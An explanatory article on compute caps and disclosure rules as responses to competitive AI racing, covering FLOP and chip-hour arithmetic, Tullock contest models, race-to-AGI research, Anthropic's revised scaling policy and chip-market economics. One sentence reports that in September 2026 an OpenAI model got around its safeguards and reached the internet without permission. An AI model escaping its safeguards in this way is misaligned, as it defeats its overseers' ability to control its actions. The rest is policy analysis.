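# Compute caps and disclosure rules in competitive AI development

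## What are compute caps and disclosure rules, and what are they meant to fix?

A compute cap is a limit on the computing power a company may use to develop artificial intelligence (AI). A disclosure rule requires the company to report how much computing power it has or uses, and sometimes for what purpose. Researchers have proposed both to address the same problem, which is that companies competing to build the most capable AI have a reason to hurry even when they would rather be careful. No AI developer appears to work under a binding compute cap today, so the evidence on what caps would do comes mostly from economic theory, from models fitted to the AI industry, and from other competitions that limit spending or equipment.

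### The problem in its simplest form

Suppose two equally strong developers each have a new model almost ready and a month to spend either testing it for dangerous behavior or making it more capable. If both test, they stay level and their products are safer. If only one tests, it falls a month behind and may lose customers and investors. Neither can see into the other's data centers, so both may skip testing, even though each would gladly test if it could count on the other to do the same.

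Skipping the test gives one side a lead if the other side tests, and keeps it from falling behind if the other side doesn't. Either reason can be enough to skip the test, and caps and disclosure rules address different reasons.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and it later called for common industry standards so that developers who take longer over testing do not lose out to faster ones.

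### Compute, FLOP and training runs

"Compute" can mean either hardware (chips and the data centers that house them) or the amount of calculation the hardware performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the amount to the distance a car has traveled. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), corresponds to the car's speed. The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, but limiting the total amount of calculation is very different from limiting chip speed.

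In a training run, a developer fits a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to data. The largest runs produce frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Where a run begins and ends is partly a matter of convention. Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final round of pre-training, in which the model learns from a large and varied body of data. The European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the same model can have a higher compute total under the law than in the research literature.

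Developers and auditors can also count in chip-hours, one chip-hour being one chip in use for one hour. The two units are linked by a short formula:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's top speed that the run achieves in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's H800 chip and a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. At 30 percent, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 94 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 100,000 chips. At 15 percent, it needs twice as many chip-hours. Because developers own several generations of chip, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

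The public has only estimates of the compute used in current frontier training runs. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, on 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That is 216 to 288 million chip-hours. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knew of before Astra, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

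### What a developer's chips are for

Training runs take up only part of a developer's compute. The chips have three main uses.

Capabilities research is work meant to make models more able. It includes training runs, the experiments that come before them, the generation and filtering of data, and the company's own use of AI models to help with any of this. Safety research is work to understand and reduce the dangers of models. Serving customers, which engineers call inference, means running finished models to answer requests. One request takes far less compute than a training run, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed the compute used to train it. Some chips are also idle at any moment, as spares, during faults, or in racks not yet in service.

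Companies rarely publish how they split their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, counting training as research, and that research took a larger share in 2024. The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu put them at about 10 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and at 12 and 23 percent for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

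Safety research is harder to measure, partly because it is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two and regulators to know too little about the work to separate them. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than leave useful capabilities work uncounted. They point out that a regulator could avoid the difficulty by counting everything a developer does as capabilities work, though the developer would then have no reason to move chips to safety.

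### Kinds of cap

A run cap limits the total FLOP of any single training run, but the developer may carry out as many smaller runs and experiments as its chips allow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses building such a limit into the hardware by restricting how chips connect to one another, since a very large run needs thousands of chips working as one machine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a related measure, a global "pause button" meant to prevent the most dangerous training runs by cutting off access to compute.

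A total cap limits all the compute that a developer may own or use. It covers use as well as ownership because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, so a limit on ownership alone would barely affect them. Google DeepMind belongs to a company whose chips also serve cloud customers and other products, so a cap on all of Google would restrict much compute that has nothing to do with frontier models. The forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a narrower cap, a fixed ceiling on research compute alone, which would let the developer serve as many customers as it can.

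A share cap limits the fraction of a developer's compute that may go to capabilities research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives 10 percent as an example, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effects of a 15 percent limit. A regulator can also impose a cap by setting minimums for other uses. AI Futures Project suggests that developers might have to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities research.

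The three caps treat unequal developers differently. Suppose one developer has a million chips and another has half a million. A share cap of 20 percent leaves them with 200,000 and 100,000 chips for capabilities research, so the larger one keeps its two-to-one advantage and can add to its allowance by buying more chips. A total cap of half a million chips makes them equal. Under a run cap, both can train a model of the permitted size if they have the time, but the larger developer can still run twice as many experiments on how best to train it.

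### Kinds of disclosure

Disclosure rules differ in what a developer has to reveal. Some concern single training runs and others concern the developer's whole stock of chips.

| Subject of the disclosure | What the recipient learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A planned run | That a large model is on the way, while there is still time to act | Approval before training, one of the measures Lifland considers |
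| A finished run | How much compute went into a model | Reports from developers and cloud providers, discussed by Sastry and colleagues |
| Chips owned or rented | The most that a developer could do | An international chip registry, also discussed by Sastry and colleagues |
| Division of use | How much compute goes to capabilities research | The audited statements that Larsen and Dean propose |

Developers already disclose some of this information without a rule aimed at AI. OpenAI has published the electrical power behind its computing, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute in their stock market listing documents. Where developers don't publish figures, outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind could use computing power equal to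 about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1 million to 2.5 million. That range is so wide that DeepMind could have been well behind OpenAI or well ahead of it.

Disclosure rules can send information to a regulator, an independent auditor, rival developers or the public, and anything made public also reaches rivals. Lifland considers the audited record essential and publication desirable. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* generally favors publication, except for sensitive information that only the US government should see. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic secrets as a risk of compute governance in general.

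This choice affects the two developers deciding whether to test. A confidential report may help a government enforce a limit, but the developers learn nothing new about each other unless the government or an auditor vouches for what it has seen.

### Thresholds and caps

Most existing law on training compute sets thresholds, which are easy to confuse with caps because both are stated in FLOP. A developer that crosses a threshold may continue but takes on duties, such as reporting the run, evaluating the model for dangerous capabilities or monitoring incidents, whereas a developer that reaches a cap has to stop. For example, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would trigger extra duties under a threshold of 10^26 but would be illegal under a cap of the same size.

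*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger". It picks out the few models that deserve closer scrutiny and spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford training runs that large. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and others can verify it afterward. The article recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold as methods improve, and does not treat compute as a precise measure of danger.

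Some proposals fall between a cap and a threshold. Lifland describes a rule that would halt all training runs above a certain size until the developer has the required safeguards in place, so the limit would act as a cap only on developers without them. IFP, a think tank, suggests thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. Policy would give companies that cross them an incentive to move compute and staff toward new applications or safety, without necessarily forbidding anything.

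### The two claims

The argument for caps is that they remove the gain from outspending rivals. If the same limit binds both developers, neither can put more compute into its model than the other while the other is testing, so a developer that spends a month testing should fall less far behind. This requires a common rule. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but the delay bound only Anthropic.

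The case for disclosure is that it removes the fear of being secretly overtaken. If audited figures show a developer that its rival has not moved chips to a hidden training effort, the developer no longer has to assume the worst and skip the test as a precaution. Larsen and Dean make this argument about developers that choose "pacing", which means deliberately slowing down so that safety work can keep up. They write that with audited disclosure, rivals and the public "can trust a company that says it is pacing", and that companies might even begin to compete on caution as the evidence of danger grows.

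A government could adopt compute caps or disclosure rules without the other. If it capped compute but kept every figure confidential, each developer would have to trust the government to catch any rival that exceeded the cap. If it required developers to publish every figure but didn't limit compute, a developer would know exactly how far ahead its rival was and would still be free to try to catch up.

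## Why do competing developers put more into speed than they would jointly choose?

The two developers deciding whether to test a model are tempted to skip the test because a month of extra work improves their chance of winning. The size of the improvement depends on how close the race is. The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the slope of a curve that plots a developer's chance of winning against its investment, with its rival's investment held fixed. The steeper the curve, the more an extra unit of effort raises the developer's chance of winning.

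Suppose the chance of winning depends only on how many months ahead a developer is, and follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Two developers that are level each have a 50 percent chance. A lead of one month raises the chance to 73 percent, two months to 88 percent, five months to 99.3 percent and six months to 99.8 percent. The first month of lead adds 23 percentage points, while the sixth adds less than half a point. A developer six months behind gains equally little by making up one of them. A month spent on testing therefore reduces the chance of winning much more for a developer that is level with its rival than for one that is far ahead or far behind. If luck alone decided the winner, speed would not affect the chance of winning, so there would be no competitive pressure to cut testing, however large the prize.

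Dafoe expects that as competitive pressure rises, some competitors will drop out because they can't keep up, and the rest will put more into winning and less into everything else they value.

### What rivals spend to win

Economists often study such races with the Tullock contest, a model in which each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. It works like a raffle in which players can buy as many tickets as they like.

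Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 90, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends 5, each has an even chance and expects to gain 45 − 5 = 40. If one raises its spending to 15, its chance of winning rises to three quarters and its expected gain rises to 67.5 − 15 = 52.5. The other's expected gain falls to 17.5, which gives it a reason to spend more too.

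To find where this stops, write V for the prize, x for one developer's effort and R for the combined effort of its rivals:

expected gain = V × x ÷ (x + R) − x

One more unit of effort adds V × R ÷ (x + R)² to the expected prize and costs 1. The developer keeps adding effort until the two are equal. With n equal competitors, R is (n − 1)x and total effort is nx, so

V × (n − 1)x ÷ (nx)² = 1, which gives x = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

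For a prize of 90, the formula gives these results:

| Competitors | Each spends | All spend together | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 45 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 33% | 10 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 72 | 20% | 3.6 |

As the number of developers grows, each spends less but their total spending rises, reaching four fifths of the prize's value when there are five. None of this spending improves anyone's odds. If two developers spent only 1 each, each would still win half the time and would expect to gain 44 instead of 22.5.

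But they would find it hard to stay at 1. Against a rival that spends 1, a developer does best by spending about 8.5, which wins about nine times in ten and raises its expected gain to 72. If the only choices were to spend 1 or 22.5, the two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by spending more, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organization RAND, frames the AI race this way.

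Competing developers put less effort into speed when they are unevenly matched. If one gets three times as much progress as the other from each unit of effort, both settle at about 16.9 units. If it gets nine times as much, both settle at 8.1. The weaker developer is too unlikely to win to justify more effort, and the stronger one faces too little competition to need it.

Overspending here means spending more than the developers would choose if they decided together and divided the proceeds. This is a different standard from what would be best for everyone. In a Tullock contest, effort only improves the odds of winning, but effort in AI also produces better models, which customers may be glad to have sooner. If speed were not also dangerous, overspending in this sense would be a problem mainly for the developers' investors.

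### Adding safety and a shared disaster

A developer has a limited supply of chips and researchers, so whatever it puts into safety it can't put into winning. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice as a contest in which each competitor divides its spending between performance, which determines how competitive it is, and safety, which determines the probability of a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an early model of the same conflict in 2016.

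Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 90, and each would lose 60 in a disaster. Moving one unit of effort from safety to speed raises a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point and the chance of disaster by the same amount. A developer that does this raises its expected prize by 0.9 and its expected loss from disaster by 0.6, so it comes out 0.3 ahead. Its rival's expected prize falls by 0.9 and its expected loss from disaster also rises by 0.6, leaving it 1.5 worse off. Together they are 1.2 worse off, because the shift raises the expected harm to both without increasing the total prize.

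The developer that moved counted only half of the harm. With five developers, it would count a fifth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the same assumption in a model fitted to the AI industry. The public may lose far more than 60, and neither developer counts that loss.

The problem would arise even if developers didn't share the harm, though sharing it makes the problem worse. If each developer's disaster hurt only that developer, the one in the example would still make the move, because it would gain 0.9 and lose 0.6. Its rival would then do the same, and the two would be level again, each with more danger than before. Dafoe argues that in contests generally, a competitor can rationally accept more risk to itself to keep up.

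### More firms, and races that nobody wants to win

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how the number of competitors changes this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Putting more into safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) once a firm reaches it.

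Their first result is that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. The Tullock contest helps show why. Suppose the whole industry has 100 units of resources, and a unit put into safety is worth 1 to the firm that puts it there. A single firm would have no rival to outrun, but two firms would devote 45 of the 100 units to speed, three would devote 60 and five would devote 72, leaving 55, 40 and 28 for safety.

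The second result is that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when their number is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but they race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda on why they don't stop: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hurt a firm just as much if it withdrew, so it may as well stay and keep its chance of the prize.

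Suppose AGI is worth 90 to the winner and its expected harm to every firm is 60, whether or not the firm takes part. A single firm expects 90 − 60 = 30, so it has a good reason to build AGI. With three equal firms, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so each expects 30 − 60 = −30 and would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that leaves while the other two carry on expects −60, so all three stay in. An executive in this position can sincerely warn about AI while building it as fast as possible, and might therefore ask for regulation that binds the whole industry.

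A third result is that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because the firms can then do more safety work alongside their work on capabilities. In such a market, a compute cap could increase the risk by leaving each firm with less for safety work, although it would also delay AGI. Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, rather than simply tax or restrict the resources firms use.

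How far these results apply to the real industry depends on several assumptions. In the model, firms see enormous value in being first and accept that catastrophe is possible. Speed and safety draw on the same resources, though in practice much research serves both. The finding about adding firms assumes that newcomers divide an existing pool of resources, but a new AI company usually brings its own investors and rents its own chips, which could add to safety work as well as to speed. The firms also divide their resources only once and can't respond later to a rival, which is why Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, class the model as a static game. Whether today's few leading developers are above or below the critical number depends on the size of the prize and the danger, and nobody can yet measure either.

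### What weakens the pressure

A business won't keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files, so a developer has to make the assistant dependable to win. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. The argument doesn't extend to catastrophic risks, which customers can't observe in everyday use. Dafoe also accepts that safety and product quality overlap, but he uses "safety" to mean the part that remains after subtracting everything that also helps a developer win. Competition tends to reduce investment only in that part.

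Liability makes developers pay for some of the harm they would otherwise ignore. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how far this helps in a model of two firms, each deciding whether to release a new system now or test it first. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, but an unsafe system may cause a catastrophe, for which the firm pays only part of the cost. Choi and his colleagues assume that an early release, taken by itself, loses money on average, so in many cases two firms that maximized their joint profit would both wait. When the firms compete, both may release early because neither wants to leave the market to the other.

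Firms in the model can also wait too long. If an early release shows the rival whether the technology is safe, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk of going first. As the danger grows, firms shift from rushing to waiting too long, and when the danger is high enough, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability would align the firms' joint interest with society's. The ratio of the harm others bear to the harm the firm pays for should equal the ratio of customers' benefit to the firm's profit. If customers gain two dollars for every dollar of profit, for example, the firm should pay for a third of the total harm. But liability set this way corrects only what the firms would choose together, and each would still want to release before the other. To remove that incentive, policymakers would have to reduce the advantage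 of going first or, where they can't, regulate releases directly.

Sharing the prize among firms also weakens the race. In a Tullock contest, how much firms spend depends on the difference between winning and losing. Two developers competing for a prize of 90 spend 22.5 each if the winner takes everything. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 30, the difference is only 30 and each spends 7.5. Some proposals would deliberately narrow this difference. Under a Windfall Clause, firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that losing then costs a firm less, since the winner can't keep the whole windfall either. If the winner had to give away half of the 90, each developer would spend 11.25.

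Several leading developers sell competing models today, which suggests that second place is worth something. Choi and colleagues list reasons why that may not last. A firm with more users collects more data for improving its model, and a firm with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Customers who have built their work around one system also find it hard to switch. Each of these effects makes an early lead more valuable and the market less likely to stay divided.

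Danger can lead firms to hold back if they can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that may speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither controls. Danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and racing is not.

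Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 percent a year if they raced, and by 10 percent if they kept to the speed of safety knowledge. Racing would then add 10 percentage points of growth a year. If it also brought a chance of disaster of more than about 10 percent a year, using an average that accounts for the danger rising over time, both firms would do better to keep to the slower speed. Neither firm has much to lose from racing when the danger is low. When it is high, the leading firm has a reason to pause even without an agreement, because in the model only the most advanced firm creates danger, so it can reduce the danger alone.

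Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know how dangerous their work is. Real developers disagree about this, and one that thinks the danger is small will race even if its rival thinks the danger is large. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also can't invest in safety and can only wait for it to improve. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar simplification, with risk falling over time at a rate set outside the model, though it discusses letting the players choose their own investment in safety as an extension. Both simplifications leave out the choice at the center of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which a firm must divide its resources between safety and speed.

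### Does the pressure show in what people and companies do?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested the idea on 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and choosing Unsafe in half of the rounds carried half the maximum risk. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

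The results didn't support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict the choice. When Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent. In the two most detailed analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this result was less certain, and in one of those analyses it could easily have been due to chance.

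Each risk in the game endangered only the player who took it, so the experiment supports Dafoe's point that a race can encourage risk-taking even when the harm isn't shared. It doesn't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every participant had a rival. The researchers looked for the copying effect only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

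Evidence from the companies is harder to find. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* refers to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Such stories can show that particular tests were rushed, but not how much less testing developers do than they would without rivals. Wikis written by language models give exact figures for how much competition has shortened testing times, but nobody can trace those figures to a company record or a published study, so they don't count as evidence.

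The best documented case is a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

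Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced the promise with something more conditional. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

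The revision also ties delay to the company's position in the race. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic now promises to delay dangerous development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This condition closely matches the slope of the winning curve. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a large lead, where the curve is flat and a delay barely reduces its chance of winning. The promise no longer applies once rivals draw level, where the curve is steep and a delay would reduce that chance much more.

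The case fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on the company's own explanation, and a company that wanted to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons could also point to its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so rivals had not yet forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. The change ended Anthropic's obligation to pause when a rival was close behind, but it didn't stop the company from slowing down. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, and it used that freedom in November when it announced a delay to its next model.

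Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive defended the change to TIME, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute and has long called for AI regulation, rejects this defense. He told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling binding rules, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

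Axios also describes a week in which competition seemed to both hurt and help a developer that limited how its models could be used. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut back its use of them. OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks within hours. Yet Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Consumers appear to have rewarded a public refusal they could understand, but they might not reward an extra month of testing they never hear about.

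Anthropic's fear that a lone pause would do little good assumes that its rivals would carry on. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The Tullock contest gives a result in between. If one of two developers competing for the prize of 90 cuts its effort from 22.5 to 10, the other's best reply is to cut its own effort only to 20. Total effort falls by a third, but the cautious developer's chance of winning also falls, from one half to one third.

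Anthropic's policy still allows for a return to the stricter standard. It includes commitments meant to keep Anthropic in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic kept the appendix on commitments related to competitors in version 3.4, published in July 2026.

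## How does compute differ from money as a constraint?

Several AI companies had plenty of money but too few chips in 2026, so a limit on their spending would have affected them very differently from a limit on their compute. A Tullock contest leaves out this difference because it counts dollars, chips and researchers' time simply as effort.

### Buying, waiting and saving

Developers can buy almost anything they need, including researchers, data, electricity and other companies, but compute is harder to buy. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher who had left to start his own company. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favor of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI.

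A large developer can sometimes raise very large sums within months. Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار* reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion early in 2026 and that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. But investors can also hesitate. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* reports that OpenAI began seeking another $30 billion in September, cut the target to $20 billion and still had trouble reaching it.

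Compute grows more slowly than money, and higher prices do little to speed it up. The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh, in *why compute might get 10x more expensive*, estimates that AI computing capacity roughly triples each year. He attributes a factor of 1.4 to better chips, 1.2 to new factories and 1.8 to AI taking over production that used to serve phones and other devices (1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3). A shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits limits new factories until at least 2030. He also expects AI to use 86 percent of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes by the end of 2027, up from 60 percent, which leaves little other production to take over. Without that source, capacity would grow only about 1.7 times a year. These are rough figures from an essay he gave himself two hours to write.

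Finished chips then need a building and a power supply. Regulation and political opposition slow the construction of data centers. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told reporters that companies often cancel announced capacity or build much less than they promised. Cloud companies once rented out clusters of chips without a long commitment, but they began to demand multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 percent of the cost upfront, as the largest developers took up the supply. A young company therefore has to guess years ahead how much compute it will need. If it guesses too high, the payments could bankrupt it, and if it guesses too low, it can't serve its customers.

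Unlike money, compute can't be saved for later. A developer that leaves 100,000 chips idle for 30 days loses 72 million chip-hours. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip in late November 2026. At that price, the loss would be about $520 million. A pause in research is therefore expensive unless the developer can switch its chips to safety work or serving customers, or rent them out. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI startups have quietly begun looking for takers for their spare capacity.

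Chips last for years, and in 2026 they held their value unusually well. Even Nvidia's six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A developer under a limit on the use of chips could therefore stockpile them. This would create an overhang, a store of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump in capability when the limit ends.

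### How easily can a regulator find, count and withhold compute?

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it), quantifiable and available from only a few suppliers. They rate compute high on all four properties and the other three inputs high on none. They don't rate money, which is also easy to count but comes from far more sources. Events since the paper came out in early 2024 mostly support it.

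AI data centers have become harder to hide as their power use has grown. In 2024, the largest AI supercomputers drew dozens of megawatts. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX. An inspector can also use a site's power supply to calculate the maximum number of chips it could run. Sastry and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's H100 systems imply about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 300 megawatts could run at most about 235,000 of them, and fewer in practice because cooling also uses power.

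Small clusters are harder to find. San Francisco Compute, a company that searches the world for spare computing power, found AI servers running in what looked like a converted chicken coop in rural America. Such a building is far too small for a frontier training run, but a developer could spread experiments over many of them. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a data center could be underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one doesn't show what its chips are computing.

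Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, but nobody can recall a published method. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Its controls on chip exports to China have had more effect, but Chinese companies could get around them by renting the same chips in other countries. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* describes a rule against this that took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centers in countries including Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil now need a US license to buy advanced chips if they supply substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Operators had 90 days to comply, but began looking for other customers within days. To withhold compute from a group of users, a government therefore has to regulate renting as well as buying, and catch smugglers. The Business Times reports allegations that a Singapore company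 moved Nvidia chips into China illegally.

Chip counts measure computing power more consistently than spending does. A chip has a known speed, memory capacity and rate of communication with other chips, while the computing power a dollar buys can change within months. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, so the same budget bought 41 percent fewer hours. Someone who saw only a developer's accounts could mistake a higher bill for a larger research effort. A developer can easily count its own chips, but outsiders need access or the developer's cooperation to count them, as the wide range of estimates for Google DeepMind shows.

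One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sastry and colleagues estimate that Nvidia has over 90 percent of the market for data center chip design. These market figures date from 2024 or earlier. Nvidia's position is probably easier to challenge than TSMC's or ASML's, because a company that designs its own chip still needs someone to make it. Advanced chips also need specialized memory in the same package, so a memory shortage would hold up production even if TSMC had spare capacity.

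When only a few companies supply compute, a regulator has fewer of them to supervise. But those companies also gain power over who can compete, especially when they develop AI themselves. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, which owns its rival xAI. It also approached Meta, another rival, which debated the request and turned it down for now, according to Hindustan Times.

### Three firms bidding for the same chips

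Suppose three firms are the only buyers of chips, each spends $30 billion, and suppliers have 3 million chips to sell. The firms spend $90 billion in total, so the price settles at $30,000 and each firm gets 1 million chips. If all three double their budgets, the price doubles to $60,000 and each still gets 1 million. The extra $90 billion goes to the suppliers and buys no additional computing.

If only one firm doubles its budget, total spending rises to $120 billion and the price per chip to $40,000. The firm that doubled gets 1.5 million chips and the other two get 750,000 each. Those two have lost a quarter of their compute even though their budgets haven't changed, which gives them a strong reason to raise more money too.

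In the short run, firms compete for shares of the available chips. As in a Tullock contest, each firm's share of the chips equals its share of the spending. The extra spending goes to suppliers, who may use it to build more factories.

If higher prices bring more chips to market, spending buys more computing but the shares stay the same. The middle row of the table assumes that supply rises in proportion to price.

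| How supply responds | One firm doubles its budget | All three double their budgets |
|---|---|---|
| No extra chips | Price $40,000; 1.5 million for that firm, 0.75 million for each rival | Price $60,000; 1 million each |
| Supply rises in proportion to price | Price about $34,600; 1.73 million and 0.87 million | Price about $42,400; 1.41 million each |
| As many chips as wanted at $30,000 | Price $30,000; 2 million and 1 million | Price $30,000; 2 million each |

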